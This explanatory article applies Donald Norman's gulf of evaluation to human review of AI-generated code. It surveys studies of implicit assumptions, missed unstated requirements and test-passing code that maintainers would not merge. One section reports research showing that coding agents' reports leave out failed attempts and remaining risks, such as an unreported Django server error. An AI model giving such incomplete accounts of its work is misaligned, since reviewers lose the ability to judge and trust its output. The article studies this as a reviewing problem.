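# Norman's gulf of evaluation and human review of AI-generated code

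## Norman's gulf of evaluation

In human-computer interaction, the gulf of evaluation is the distance between a system's actual state and a person's ability to perceive that state, interpret it and compare it with their goals. The term comes from Donald Norman's *Cognitive Engineering* (1986), a book chapter on why people find computers and many simpler devices so hard to use. Norman, then a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, took his examples from bathtubs, refrigerators and word processors. People who review code written by language models now face the same gulf. Here, a reviewer is anyone who must judge the code, whether a professional developer or a user who cannot program. Reviewers must also judge whether the code meets requirements that nobody wrote down, and it is unclear when they can do this.

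Norman's theory divides judging a system into steps, any one of which can fail while the others go well. This makes it useful to people who review AI-generated code, although he did not have them in mind.

### Goals and physical states

Norman's theory starts from a mismatch between people's goals and a machine's state. People hold their goals in what Norman calls psychological variables, which relate to their needs and concerns, while a machine's state is the set of values of its physical variables. Someone running a bath, for example, cares about the water's temperature and how fast the tub fills, but the taps control the separate flows of hot and cold water. Total flow is the sum of the two rates, and temperature depends on their difference or ratio, so neither tap corresponds to a variable the bather cares about. With two separate spouts, it can also be hard to tell whether the mixture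 is right. A mixing spout helps with this because the water arrives already combined.

In general, suppose a device has two control mechanisms, M₁ and M₂, and two physical variables, V₁ and V₂. Each variable may depend on both controls, so that V₁ = f(M₁, M₂) and V₂ = g(M₁, M₂), and the system's state is S = h(V₁, V₂). To change something, a person has to work out which state would satisfy their goal, and then which settings of M₁ and M₂ would produce that state. Afterwards, they have to interpret S and compare that interpretation with the goal, and even with only two variables, there are many chances for error in this process.

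Norman represents these two discrepancies as gulfs. The gulf of execution is the distance from a person's goals to the actions a system accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the distance from the system's state back to those goals. He credits the image to his colleagues Jim Hollan and Ed Hutchins, who suggested it while revising a companion chapter.

Crossing both gulfs takes seven stages. A person sets a goal, forms an intention to act, works out a sequence of actions and carries it out. The person then perceives the state of the system, interprets it, and evaluates it against the goal and the intention. Perceiving corresponds to carrying out the actions, interpreting to working out the sequence, and evaluating to forming the intention.

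Norman acknowledges that the division into stages is an approximation. In earlier talks he had counted four stages, and he did not believe that clean, separable stages exist. He kept the division because it helps in analysing real systems. People skip stages, repeat them and take them out of order. An operator monitoring an industrial process may begin at perception, when an alarm goes off, and form a goal only afterwards. A developer who opens AI-generated code that a colleague requested is in much the same position, because the developer sees the output first and has to reconstruct its purpose.

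### How evaluation fails

The gulf of evaluation has four segments, in this order: the interface's output display, the user's perception of the display, the user's interpretation of it, and the comparison of that interpretation with the original goals and intention. The designer controls the display, and the user carries out the other three. Problems can occur in any segment. The display can omit important information, or the user can overlook information, misread it, or read it correctly but compare it with the wrong goal.

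Norman's own refrigerator is a good example of trouble with interpretation. It had two compartments, a freezer and one for fresh food, and a control labelled for each. The controls interacted, although an owner would expect each to set the temperature of its own compartment. The instruction plate gave settings in pairs, so even an owner who wanted only the fresh food colder had to set both controls, then allow 24 hours for the temperatures to stabilise. Norman suspected that the refrigerator had only one cooling mechanism and one thermostat. Presumably one control set the thermostat and the other set how much of the cold air went to each compartment.

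An owner who turns a refrigerator control on Monday may find the milk too warm on Tuesday. The warmth is easy to perceive but close to impossible to interpret for someone who does not know the mechanism, because the thermostat and the division of air could each be at fault, and by then the owner may not remember the old settings. Norman thought that a good description of which control affected which function would probably have made the task workable. A brighter dial or a better thermometer would not have helped in the same way, since the owner could already observe the temperature. The owner lacked a conceptual model, an idea of how the refrigerator works that would connect the observation to a cause.

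The letter in the same chapter presents a different difficulty. Someone has written it on a 1980s word-processing system, which keeps the text in a source file with formatting marks. The writer prints a draft, decides that it doesn't look right, and forms the intention to improve its appearance. That intention gives little guidance, so after some thought the writer settles on a narrower one, to change the indented paragraphs to block paragraphs. This requires a third intention, to replace each ".pp" in the source file with ".sp". The writer makes the edits but can't judge the letter's appearance from the source file, and so needs a fourth intention, to format the file and print it again, in order to evaluate the first two.

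This example illustrates what Norman calls the problem of level. Outcomes exist at several levels, and each has to be matched with an intention at the same level. The writer can confirm in the source file that every ".pp" has become ".sp", but only the printout will show whether the paragraphs are now blocks. Even if every edit worked, the writer may decide that the letter looks no better. The overall goal is to convey a message to the recipient, and a handsome printout is weak evidence that the letter does so. Norman remarked that the usual kinds of display do not help with this problem. Much the same problem arises in software, where a reviewer can verify a change line by line and still not know whether it does what the user needed.

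Delay makes each of these comparisons harder. When a system's state changes long after the action, the user may have forgotten the details of the action or the intention behind it, and so has nothing definite to compare the outcome with. The refrigerator is the extreme case, but a developer who gives a program a task in the morning and reads the result in the afternoon has a milder form of the same problem.

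Norman warns that extra information meant to help people evaluate can distract them and interfere with choosing what to do next. Too little information leaves them bewildered about what is happening. He treats the choice as a tradeoff, in which a fuller display helps a user who is in doubt but takes up screen space and time. Computers can now draw a page of text without a noticeable wait, but people still take as long to read it, and for a reviewer the reading time is usually what matters.

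### Bridging the gulf

On this account, the only ways to bridge a gulf are to move the system closer to the user or the user closer to the system. Designers move the system closer by building an interface whose output matches the terms in which people think. Users move closer through training and experience. Norman gave designers the main responsibility because of how users come to understand a system.

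Norman distinguishes the design model, the user's model and the system image. The design model is the designer's conception of the system, and the user's model is the conception the user builds up. The system image is everything about the system that the user encounters, including knobs, keyboards, displays, manuals, help facilities and error messages. Users cannot see the design model, so they form their own model entirely from the system image. If the image is obscure or inconsistent, the user's model will probably be wrong, even if the design is sensible. Norman added that people do not always read documentation, so the rest of the image has to convey most of the information.

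The system image matters more as tools do more by themselves. Norman wanted "intelligent" tools, and complained that a pinball construction game followed his actions rather than his intentions. But he also saw that an intelligent tool can leave its user a bystander, watching unexplained operations. He recommended building tools that "make visible their operations and assumptions". This closely resembles a present-day proposal that a language model should state, together with its code, the assumptions it made in writing it. Norman made his recommendation in 1986 without testing whether users would read such statements or judge them well.

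Norman later described the gulf of evaluation, in the 2013 edition of *The Design of Everyday Things*, as the effort a person must expend to interpret the state of a device and to determine how well it has met their expectations. Feedback and a good conceptual model help bridge the gulf. His story of a stuck filing cabinet shows why feedback alone may not be enough. His landlady could tell that the drawer was stuck when she pulled it and it didn't move, but when Norman then twisted and pushed the front panel, the cabinet gave no sign of whether he was getting closer to opening it. He kept trying because, in his conceptual model of the cabinet, a mechanism inside was out of alignment. Eventually he hit the cabinet and it opened.

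In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) discussed interfaces in which people act on visible objects on a screen instead of typing commands. They argued that practice makes a gulf easier to cross without making it smaller. An experienced user of a badly designed program may find it perfectly direct because memory has replaced planning, but the user still has to translate between the program's terms and their own goals. On this view, an expert who reads code quickly has learned to cross the gulf of evaluation in familiar places but has not closed it, and could be as lost as anyone in an unfamiliar kind of code.

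Hutchins and colleagues also divided the distance into two kinds. Semantic distance concerns the relation between what the user has in mind and the meaning of what the interface expresses. On the evaluation side, it is the amount of mental processing a user needs to determine whether they have reached the goal. Their example is a person who wants to control how fast the water rises in a tank. If the meter shows only the current level, the person has to watch it for a while, remember earlier readings and work out the rate of change. The meter provides all the necessary information, but displaying the rate directly would remove the need for this calculation.

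Articulatory distance is the gap between the meaning of an expression and its physical form. A person following a changing quantity can read it from a moving graph or a table of numbers. Both may contain the same information, and so have equal semantic distance, but the graph has less articulatory distance because its shape resembles the change. In the stages given earlier, interpretation covers articulatory distance, from form to meaning, and comparison covers semantic distance, from meaning to goal. Tidier formatting reduces articulatory distance for a code reviewer, but it does not reduce semantic distance if the reviewer wants to know whether customers will be charged twice and has only a list of altered functions.

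Users can also shorten semantic distance by coming to think about the task in the system's terms. Hutchins and colleagues warned that this change in thinking may prevent some intentions from ever arising. They also argued that even an invisible interface doesn't help people who can't formulate an intention because they don't know the subject well enough. Hutchins and colleagues were writing about execution, but the point seems to apply equally to evaluation. A perfectly clear account of how a payroll program rounds overtime is of little use to someone who doesn't know the rule the program is supposed to follow.

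Both of these works offer analysis and well-chosen cases rather than experiments, and Hutchins and colleagues admitted that they knew of no way to measure the tradeoffs they described. The gulf therefore has no unit, and anyone who claims that a tool narrows it needs some other measure, such as how often the tool's users judge the outcome correctly.

### From a request to a pull request

A language model takes in text and produces more text. In the simplest case, a user describes a program and the model returns the code. A coding agent, by contrast, is a language model that reads, writes and runs code over many steps with little supervision. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model combines the user's request with standing instructions and a description of the available tools to form the prompt. The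 software then converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text. From these the model produces new tokens, which are converted back into text.

The model returns either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the software carries out the request, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model produces a final message. In Bolin's example, that message is a single sentence saying that the agent has added the file the user asked for. The main product is usually the files that the agent has written or edited.

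Developers check AI-generated code partly by reading it and partly with tests. A test is a small piece of code that runs part of a program on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. *Testing Overview*, Bender's chapter on practice at Google, gives the example of a calculator that must return −3 when it subtracts 5 from 2. A large collection of tests, or test suite, can show a good deal about whether a product conforms to its intended design. It also saves reviewers work, because they can confirm that each case has a passing test instead of tracing it through the code in their heads. But somebody has to think of each case first. If nobody asked what the calculator should do with a number too large for it to store, every test can pass while that question remains unanswered.

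In many projects, finished work arrives as a pull request, a set of proposed code changes with a written description, submitted for review before the changes join the project. *About pull requests*, a guide from the code-hosting company GitHub, lists what a reviewer finds there. One page holds the description and the discussion. Others hold the history of the changes, the results of automated checks such as tests, and the "diff", a line-by-line display of what the author added and removed. If the reviewer is satisfied and the required checks pass, the changes can go in.

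Coding agents now submit pull requests themselves. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) compares the descriptions of 33,596 pull requests from five agents. When GitHub's own agent, Copilot, finishes a task and requests a review, the project's automated workflows do not run by default. GitHub advises the reviewer to inspect the changes before approving a run, because the workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. If the project runs its tests through these workflows, the reviewer may have to form a first judgement without test results. The diff is like the letter's source file with its formatting marks, and a run of the program is like the printout.

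A user who cannot program may find the diff useless and have to rely on the agent's messages and on trying out the program. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) places a central difficulty of AI-assisted development at the gulf of evaluation. It describes a user who kept careful archives of prompts but understood only a very small fraction of the resulting code.

A coding agent's messages leave out much of what happened during its work. For *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote thousands of factual questions about agents' runs on 37 coding tasks, such as which attempts had failed and which risks remained. A language model with the full record of a run answered 92.7% correctly, while one with only the user's instructions and the agent's reports answered 52.0% correctly. The second model could not see the code changes, so the figures describe the reports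 and not everything a human reviewer could discover. Some of the missing information would have mattered to a reviewer. In one run on Django, a widely used web framework, the agent had noticed that changing a password with certain custom user accounts could cause a server error on the person's other devices instead of a normal logout. The reports did not convey this condition, and the model that had only the reports could not recover it.

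## What an implicit requirement is, and how often generated code misses one

A request for code leaves many choices open, and a model has to make them to produce a working program. The model may not report these choices, and some won't suit the user. An implicit assumption is a choice built into the code that the request did not settle and that could reasonably have gone another way. An implicit requirement is something the code must do or respect that the request does not state. A reviewer can in principle find implicit assumptions by comparing the code with the request, but implicit requirements come from the user's needs, and the code may miss one without anyone noticing.

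### Choices the request left open

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) defines an implicit assumption in terms of a prompt and the code a model produces from it. A proposition is an implicit assumption if the prompt does not state it, the code behaves as though it were true, and at least one alternative to it would also satisfy the prompt but lead to meaningfully different code. Wu counts two versions of the code as meaningfully different when they behave observably differently on some input that the prompt does not exclude.

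The condition on behaviour limits assumptions to those in the code that the model actually wrote. If a login program contains no code to expire tokens, a one-hour expiry is not one of its assumptions, even though many login programs have one. The condition on alternatives excludes anything that every correct answer would have to do. A program that totals an invoice has to add, so its use of addition is not an assumption.

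Wu's main example is a request for a user authentication system that checks credentials and returns a session token, a string that shows on later visits that the user has already logged in. A typical model answers in fewer than a dozen lines of code and makes at least five unstated choices. The code hashes passwords with MD5, a broken method of scrambling them before storage, where a careful developer would use a stronger one such as bcrypt. Its tokens are plain random identifiers that never expire. After three failed attempts, it raises a generic exception without the structured details that other software could act on. It keeps sessions in memory, so they vanish when the program stops. It also searches records one at a time, which becomes slow as their number grows.

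All five choices fit the wording of the request, and the program would probably pass a test that logs in once with the right password and once with a wrong one. Wu calls code "working-but-wrong" when it passes its tests but violates project conventions, security policies or the developer's intent.

The number five is somewhat arbitrary, because a count of assumptions depends on how finely someone divides them. The choice about failed attempts, for example, contains at least three decisions: to limit attempts at all, to set the limit at three, and to signal the failure with a bare exception.

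The definition also leaves unclear who must be able to observe the difference between two versions of the code. Wu argues that MD5 and bcrypt satisfy it because they produce different outputs for any password. But a person logging in sees neither output, and the login succeeds or fails in the same way with both. A linear search and a faster one can also return the same record, so they differ observably only if running time counts as behaviour. The definition seems to assume an observer who can look inside the program and time it, which many reviewers cannot do.

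Even very short programs contain such choices. Wu's example is a request to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered in seven lines. Its function makes four choices that were not specified in the request: it returns the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers, stops at the first pair it finds, returns an empty list if there is no pair, and uses extra memory to save time.

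Wu assembled 180 short programming tasks with 676 implicit assumptions and sorted the assumptions into six categories to see which kinds are common. Every task had at least two assumptions, and the average task had 3.8 in about eleven lines of code.

| Category | What the code has to settle | Share of tasks with at least one | Share of all assumptions | Choice in the login example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
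| Input validation | Which inputs to accept, and in what format and range | 86% | 30% | None of the five |
| Error policy | How to signal a failure | 81% | 25% | Bare exception |
| Performance | Which algorithm and data structures to use | 76% | 22% | Linear search |
| Data format | What form the output takes | 75% | 21% | Plain tokens without expiry |
| Persistence | Where and how to store data | 4% | 1% | Sessions in memory |
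| Security | How to protect data and control access | 3% | 1% | MD5 hashing |

The low figures for persistence and security mostly reflect the choice of tasks. All thirteen of these assumptions came from the 30 tasks that Wu wrote specially, and the other 150, taken from two public collections of short exercises, contained none. Someone who asks for a working website will presumably meet both categories much more often, and Wu notes that a single weak choice in cryptography can invalidate an entire system. The categories seem usable, since two developers who independently sorted the assumptions in those 30 tasks agreed on 88.3% of them before discussion. However, one of the two developers was an author. GPT-4o also proposed the original list of categories, so the table may be missing kinds of assumption that GPT-4o tends to overlook.

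### Missing requirements and unclear ones

A request can also go wrong because its wording is unclear, which is a different problem from saying nothing at all. Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026), in *HiddenLens*, draw the distinction in terms of sets. For a requirement sentence R, let W(R) be everything that a competent software architect would have to take as true in order to implement R correctly, and let E(R) be the part of W(R) that the sentence states. The hidden assumptions are what remains:

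A(R) = W(R) \ E(R)

On this account, a stated proposition is ambiguous if it has conflicting interpretations and vague if it is not precise enough. A hidden assumption is missing from the sentence. In the login request, "credentials" is arguably ambiguous, because it could mean passwords or something else, such as fingerprints. A request for a "secure" login would be vague. Token expiry is a hidden assumption, because the request doesn't mention it.

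Despite the name, these hidden assumptions are closer to implicit requirements than to implicit assumptions in Wu's sense. They are conditions for a correct implementation that exist before anyone writes code. A choice that a model builds into its code can be a mistake, as MD5 hashing is here. Wu allows an implicit assumption to arise from ambiguous wording as well as from omissions, so a model that takes "credentials" to mean passwords has made one.

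Singh and colleagues say absent requirements are hard to detect because nothing in the text marks their absence, what counts as necessary depends on the domain, and a single sentence may imply several kinds of requirement. Their tool does not fully fit their definition. It first searches the sentence for unclear terms and returns the sentence unchanged if it finds none. Most of their examples start from a vague word such as "quickly", which they expand into a response time below 200 milliseconds. By their definition, "quickly" is a stated requirement that lacks precision. Their example of "patient data" fits better because the phrase is clear enough but implies compliance with American health privacy law and a need for audit records.

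A reviewer who sees a vague word like "quickly" can ask how quickly. But they have no such reason to ask about expiry when they read the login request, unless they already know that tokens should expire.

### When an unstated requirement binds

Users have many wishes that they never express, and it would be odd to call code defective for not meeting all of them, so some rule is needed for deciding which unstated requirements count. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited coding benchmarks, which are sets of programming tasks with tests that decide whether a model's solution is correct. They took solutions that had passed and wrote further tests for requirements that the official tests had not checked. When the task description did not state a requirement, they needed such a rule to decide whether failing it was the model's fault.

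People routinely omit what they expect any reader to infer. The philosopher Paul Grice described this as part of ordinary conversation. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Noriaki Kano's research on product quality includes a similar idea, "must-be" features, which customers take for granted and so never request. Such omissions are harmless if the writer and the reader share the relevant background, but otherwise the reader has no way of knowing that the requirement exists.

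Nobody can directly observe what a reader can infer, so Yao and colleagues use the models themselves as readers. For each unstated requirement q, they write a test that the benchmark's reference solution passes. A model "skips" q if most of its otherwise passing solutions fail this test, and ρ(q) is the fraction of models that skip q. If ρ(q) is at most one half, the requirement binds, meaning that every solution that fails the test counts as wrong. If ρ(q) is above one half, they attribute the problem to the task description and don't count the failing solutions as wrong. They count models instead of individual solutions so that a model with many runs does not dominate. A requirement stated in the description always binds, however many models skip it.

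One of their cases shows why such a rule is attractive. The task was to add alerts to Updo, a program that monitors websites. In the test, Updo should announce a recovery after two successful checks in a row and include a counter of successes. The description did not specify whether the counter should show the completed streak or start again from zero. The reference solution resets the counter first and reports 0, while all seven audited solutions reported 2. Both behaviours are coherent, so it would be unfair to call the seven solutions wrong. Yao and colleagues found at least one requirement of this sort in 29 of the 113 original programming tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark.

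The rule's acknowledged weakness is that a model may skip a requirement that is clear. Training that rewards models for passing tests does not reward behaviour the tests don't check, and the software around an agent often includes instructions to make minimal changes. Models may also share a misreading. Suppose that three models out of four hashed passwords with MD5. Under the rule, the request would be at fault, but the passwords would be no safer. The same omission could also be excusable one year and a fault the next, only because the models had improved. The rule may be acceptable for scoring a benchmark, where fairness to the solution matters, but it is a poor guide to what the user needs.

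Other researchers rely on human judgement instead. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested agents on requests to a simulated iPhone, and their scenarios cover four categories of unstated requirement:

- Implicit reasoning concerns goals that the user's situation reveals. Someone who turns on Do Not Disturb for a medical appointment may still want calls from emergency contacts.
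- Catastrophic risk concerns irreversible actions. A request to delete old documents to free up space does not extend to active projects or to files without a backup.
- Privacy and security concern boundaries that users take for granted. Before forwarding an email thread to a new vendor, an agent should remove internal comments about pricing.
- Accessibility concerns the user's own abilities. Setting up video calls for someone with impaired vision should include larger text and voice guidance.

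For each scenario, two independent experts checked that the expectation was widely shared and that an agent could discover it by exploring the phone. A coding agent can often discover expectations in a similar way, by reading the rest of a project to see how earlier code handles errors or stores passwords. A model that receives only a one-sentence request doesn't have access to this information.

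AI developers also have to decide how far their models should go beyond the literal request. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes several things a model should attend to in a request. "Immediate desires" are the specific outcomes the user is asking for, which the model should interpret neither too literally nor too liberally. "Final goals" are the motives behind those desires. "Background desiderata" are implicit standards that a response should meet, even though the user might not mention them if asked to state their final goals. Its example is that a user would probably not want the model to switch to another programming language.

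This makes the user the standard, whereas Yao and colleagues use the typical reader. It also distinguishes inferring a need from acting on it. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one it was asked to fix, it should point them out, because the user probably wants the code as a whole to work, but it need not fix them. The document describes Anthropic's intentions, and Askell and colleagues say that Claude's behaviour might not always match them.

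These approaches differ partly because they answer different questions. Deciding whether the model is at fault involves asking if a competent reader could have inferred the requirement, while deciding whether the code is good enough involves asking if the user needs it. Norman's gulf of evaluation concerns the second question, since the reviewer has to compare the program with the user's goals. The model may be excused for missing a requirement that no model could have guessed, but the reviewer still has to notice that the code misses it.

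### Three hard cases

Users notice some requirements only when the code breaks them. Suppose the owner of an online shop restarts the server and every customer has to log in again. The owner may never have thought about where the program stores its sessions, but will object immediately. The requirement seems to have existed all along, because the owner already wanted customers to stay logged in. This is less clear when the user forms the preference only after seeing the result, as when Norman's letter writer chose block paragraphs after printing a draft. If the writer had no preference about paragraph style before then, the first draft can hardly have missed a requirement about it.

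A reasonable test is whether the user would have agreed to the requirement beforehand if someone had described the situation plainly. The shop owner would have, and so would a user who never thought to specify a programming language. The test is hypothetical and hard to apply afterwards, because someone whose customers have just complained is likely to say that they always wanted sessions to survive a restart.

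The test also needs some adjustment for requirements the user has never heard of. A shop owner who cannot program has no opinion about MD5, and might agree to it if the developer mentioned it casually. But the owner does not want a thief who copies the database to be able to recover the customers' passwords, and MD5 undermines that goal. Singh and colleagues handle this by appealing to what a competent architect would need to assume, so a requirement can belong to the user even though only an expert could state it.

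Experts may present their own tastes as the user's needs. A software architect might insist on replacing the linear search in a login system for a club with forty members, where nobody would notice the delay. The same search could make a large shop's login system unusable. An expert's requirement should therefore count only if it serves one of the user's goals in the circumstances where the program will run. The club's linear search is an implicit assumption that breaks no requirement.

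Code can also miss a requirement by leaving something out. Yao and colleagues describe a task that required Navidrome, a music server, to record each album's image files. A solution by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol added the necessary field to the album record but never created the matching database column, so the program had nowhere to store the information. The solution still passed because the only official test checked that the program could collect an image's filename from a folder. The repository already contained tests that would have exposed the error, but the benchmark did not run them.

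The Navidrome task stated that the database needed a new column, so a careful reviewer could have checked the description and noticed that the code lacked one. When the requirement is also unstated, the reviewer has nothing to look for in either the request or the code. Wu's definition can cover the login program's tokens, for example, because the code behaves as though tokens should last forever. But the code also behaves as though nobody will ever need to reset a password, use a second factor to log in or inspect a record of failed attempts. Each of these assumptions has an alternative that fits the request and would produce different code. There is therefore no clear limit to the implicit assumptions in even a tiny program, and a reviewer can tell which omissions matter only with some knowledge of the user's needs.

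### Passing tests and missing requirements

Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, directly measured how often code passes a visible test while violating a requirement the request left out. They took 49 problems from HumanEval+, a public collection of short Python exercises. For each problem, they wrote a full description and then removed some of its constraints. The models received the shortened description and one test they could pass without knowing the missing constraints. Hidden tests then checked whether the code met those constraints.

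Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each wrote five solutions to every problem. For each problem, Haing and colleagues calculated an intent violation rate:

IVR = (solutions that pass the visible test but fail at least one hidden test) / (solutions that pass the visible test)

They then averaged this rate over the problems for which the model had at least one passing solution. Sonnet 4.6 passed the visible tests 94.3% of the time and had an average violation rate of 54.5% (95% CI 40.4% to 68.1%). GPT-4.1 passed 92.7% of the time and had an average violation rate of 63.5% (95% CI 50.0% to 76.5%). The intervals are wide because there were so few problems, and they overlap, so the study does not establish that either model is better.

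The violations were consistent within each problem. For 45 of the 47 problems that counted for Sonnet 4.6, and 42 of the 46 for GPT-4.1, either all of the model's passing solutions violated the hidden constraints or none did. A reviewer who compared several versions from the same model would therefore often have found the same mistake in all of them.

Whether missing a removed constraint counts as a mistake depends on the problem. In one problem, the shortened description was to return a sorted copy of a list. The removed constraint was to sort in ascending order if the sum of the first and last elements is odd, and in descending order if it is even. In another, the task was to swap upper and lower case letters, and the removed constraint was to reverse the text if it contains no letters. No competent programmer would infer either constraint, and all five solutions to each problem missed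 it. Under Yao and colleagues' rule, a constraint that both models consistently skip would not be binding.

Two other problems, both with a hidden constraint that the output should be in ascending order, show how much depends on the task. Every passing solution from both models violated the constraint when asked for the unique elements of a list. For the prime factors of a number, every solution satisfied it, but the models did not need to infer the requirement because the standard method of factorising happens to produce the factors in ascending order.

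The violation rate is therefore a poor measure of how well models understand what people leave unsaid. It is better evidence about tests, because a reviewer who relied on the visible test would have accepted every violating solution, whatever the reason for the violation. The study has other limits. One person decided what the developer "intended". Both models may have seen the original exercises in training, which would presumably have helped them guess the missing constraints, and neither model is close to the current frontier.

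Hidden tests taken from real projects can be unfair in a similar way. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests in a pull request can be too strict, because developers wrote them to validate one specific change, not to define what any correct solution must do. A solution can fail such a test and still do everything the user needed.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter used expert checks to try to avoid unfair requirements, but the agents still did badly. They ran 16 models on 205 scenarios. The best, GPT-5.2-pro, satisfied every criterion in only 48.3% of them, Claude Opus 4.5 in 39.5%, and the weakest model in 4.9%. In one scenario, the user asks to connect a colleague's AirPods so that each of them can listen to a podcast through one earbud. The phone is set to stereo with the balance far to the right, so the agent has to switch to mono and centre the balance for both people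 to hear the whole programme properly. Agents often did part of what was necessary, and GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the criteria on average. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partial failures and found that agents often acted without first looking for information available to them.

These percentages do not show how often agents miss unstated requirements in everyday use. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model passed and at least one failed, and they did not let the agents ask the user questions. Comparing the models is somewhat more informative and suggests that newer models were not always better at this. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of scenarios, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 passed 20.5% and 33.7%. Since the scenarios concern phone settings, any conclusion about code is indirect.

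METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, provides more direct evidence about software. Its *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but that the projects could not easily have used without changes. METR examined one attempt at each task by hand and asked whether the project could merge it without substantial extra work. Besides errors in the core functionality, the reviewers looked for inadequate tests, missing documentation, formatting problems and other weaknesses in the code. Projects expect contributors to avoid most of these problems even when the task doesn't mention them.

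In the larger study that followed, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests that AI agents had written for those projects. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in Python projects, which uses automated tests to determine whether an agent has resolved an issue. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written the code. They could accept it or request changes, and they gave a main reason for each rejection.

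The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only about 68% of them. METR therefore expressed each model's score as a percentage of this baseline, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points higher on the automated tests than in the maintainers' reviews. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the agents' test-passing pull requests.

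The maintainers rated the human solutions, on average, as about 90% of the way to acceptable, which suggests that much of the disagreement over the rejected ones concerned finishing touches. Merge standards seem to vary between maintainers, and perhaps over time, so the implicit requirements an agent tries to meet depend partly on who reviews the code.

Some maintainers rejected the code because it did not resolve the issue, which was an explicit requirement. Others objected that it broke unrelated parts of the program, was verbose, or ignored the project's standards. These objections fit the definition of a missed implicit requirement well, since an issue report rarely asks the developer to leave everything else working.

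METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents because maintainers would normally expect tests. But each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor could revise the code after receiving comments. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems and does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figures may be out of date.

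Yao and colleagues found a much lower figure on the same benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, where 7.6% of passing solutions violated a requirement that the task stated or implied. Across all five benchmarks they tested, the proportion was 34.4% (1,545 of 4,487). Part of the difference from METR's result on SWE-bench Verified may be due to the models and projects tested, since Yao and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and METR's sample covered only three of the benchmark's twelve projects. The two groups also used different criteria. Yao and colleagues counted a solution as wrong only if they could write a test that it failed and the reference solution passed. The maintainers in METR's study could reject code that passed every test because it was hard to read or did not follow the project's conventions.

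## What changes when a language model writes the code

Norman's bather and letter writer operate their systems step by step, whereas someone who asks a language model for a program describes a result and leaves the steps to the model. Several researchers have concluded that Norman's two gulfs need additions to cover this case, although some of what they add is already in his account under another name.

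### Specification, process and evaluation

*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle of three steps: the user provides an input, the system acts on it, and the user assesses the output. It defines a kind of alignment for each step. Specification alignment means that the user and the AI agree on what the AI should produce, and process alignment means that they agree on how the AI should produce it. Evaluation alignment means that the user gets help in checking and understanding the result.

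Their example is the request "Write a TODO app", which leaves open the programming language, the platform and the features. To align on the specification, a coding assistant could reply that it will write an app in JavaScript and HTML that lets users add and delete items. To align on the process, it could name the libraries and coding style it will use. When the code is ready, the user has to determine whether the app works and meets their requirements. The assistant can help by commenting the code, explaining it in plain language, or running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm.

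Suppose the user also expects the list to remain after they close the browser. The proposed specification mentions adding and deleting but not saving, and the user may approve it because everything in it is right. A trial in the sandbox will also go well unless the user closes and reopens the app. Every form of alignment can therefore seem to succeed even though the code misses a requirement the user never stated.

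Terry and colleagues derive a gulf from each kind of alignment. Their Specification Gulf corresponds to Norman's gulf of execution, and their Validation Gulf seems to be mostly a new name for his gulf of evaluation. They distinguish the Validation Gulf from Norman's gulf because he was concerned with the current state of a system, while they are concerned with verifying and understanding an output. But Norman's user also had to compare the state with a goal, and a folder of new code is a state in much the same sense as a tub of water.

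The Process Gulf is the difference between how a person and an AI would produce the same result. It spans both of Norman's gulfs, because a user may want to control the process and also to inspect it when judging the output. Terry and colleagues also observe that alignment can happen before, during or after the work. A list of assumptions delivered with the code is a late form of specification alignment. This may be efficient when changes are easy to make, but they recommend agreeing on the specification beforehand if the AI's actions are costly, dangerous or irreversible.

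They also make the stronger claim that these gulfs may be theoretically impossible to bridge fully when an AI is sufficiently advanced, whereas Norman expected good design to deal with his. They think verification is hard partly because the correctness of arbitrary code is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can settle it for every program. A reviewer may still be able to settle it for a particular forty-line function. Their other reason, that the output may exceed the user's expertise, is more relevant, and it depends on the user as well as the AI.

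### The gulf of envisioning

Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, locate the new difficulty earlier, before the user has written a prompt. The gulf of envisioning is the distance between a person's initial intentions and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with them. They divide it into three gaps and illustrate them with the request "Write a toast for Taylor". The capability gap is the difficulty of working out how to do the task, such as what the toast should cover and in what order. The instruction gap is the difficulty of putting this into words that the model will interpret as intended. The intentionality gap is the difficulty of knowing what to expect from the output.

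The capability and instruction gaps elaborate on Norman's gulf of execution. Norman's model already included a stage for forming an intention, but Subramonyam and colleagues argue that later interface research mostly took that stage for granted.

For a reviewer, the intentionality gap matters most. People who write their own toast decide what they want it to achieve as they plan, draft and revise it, whereas those who only give a model the goal go straight to evaluating a finished text. Subramonyam and colleagues expect the second group to have trouble telling whether the model could do better, and to become attached to the first version they see.

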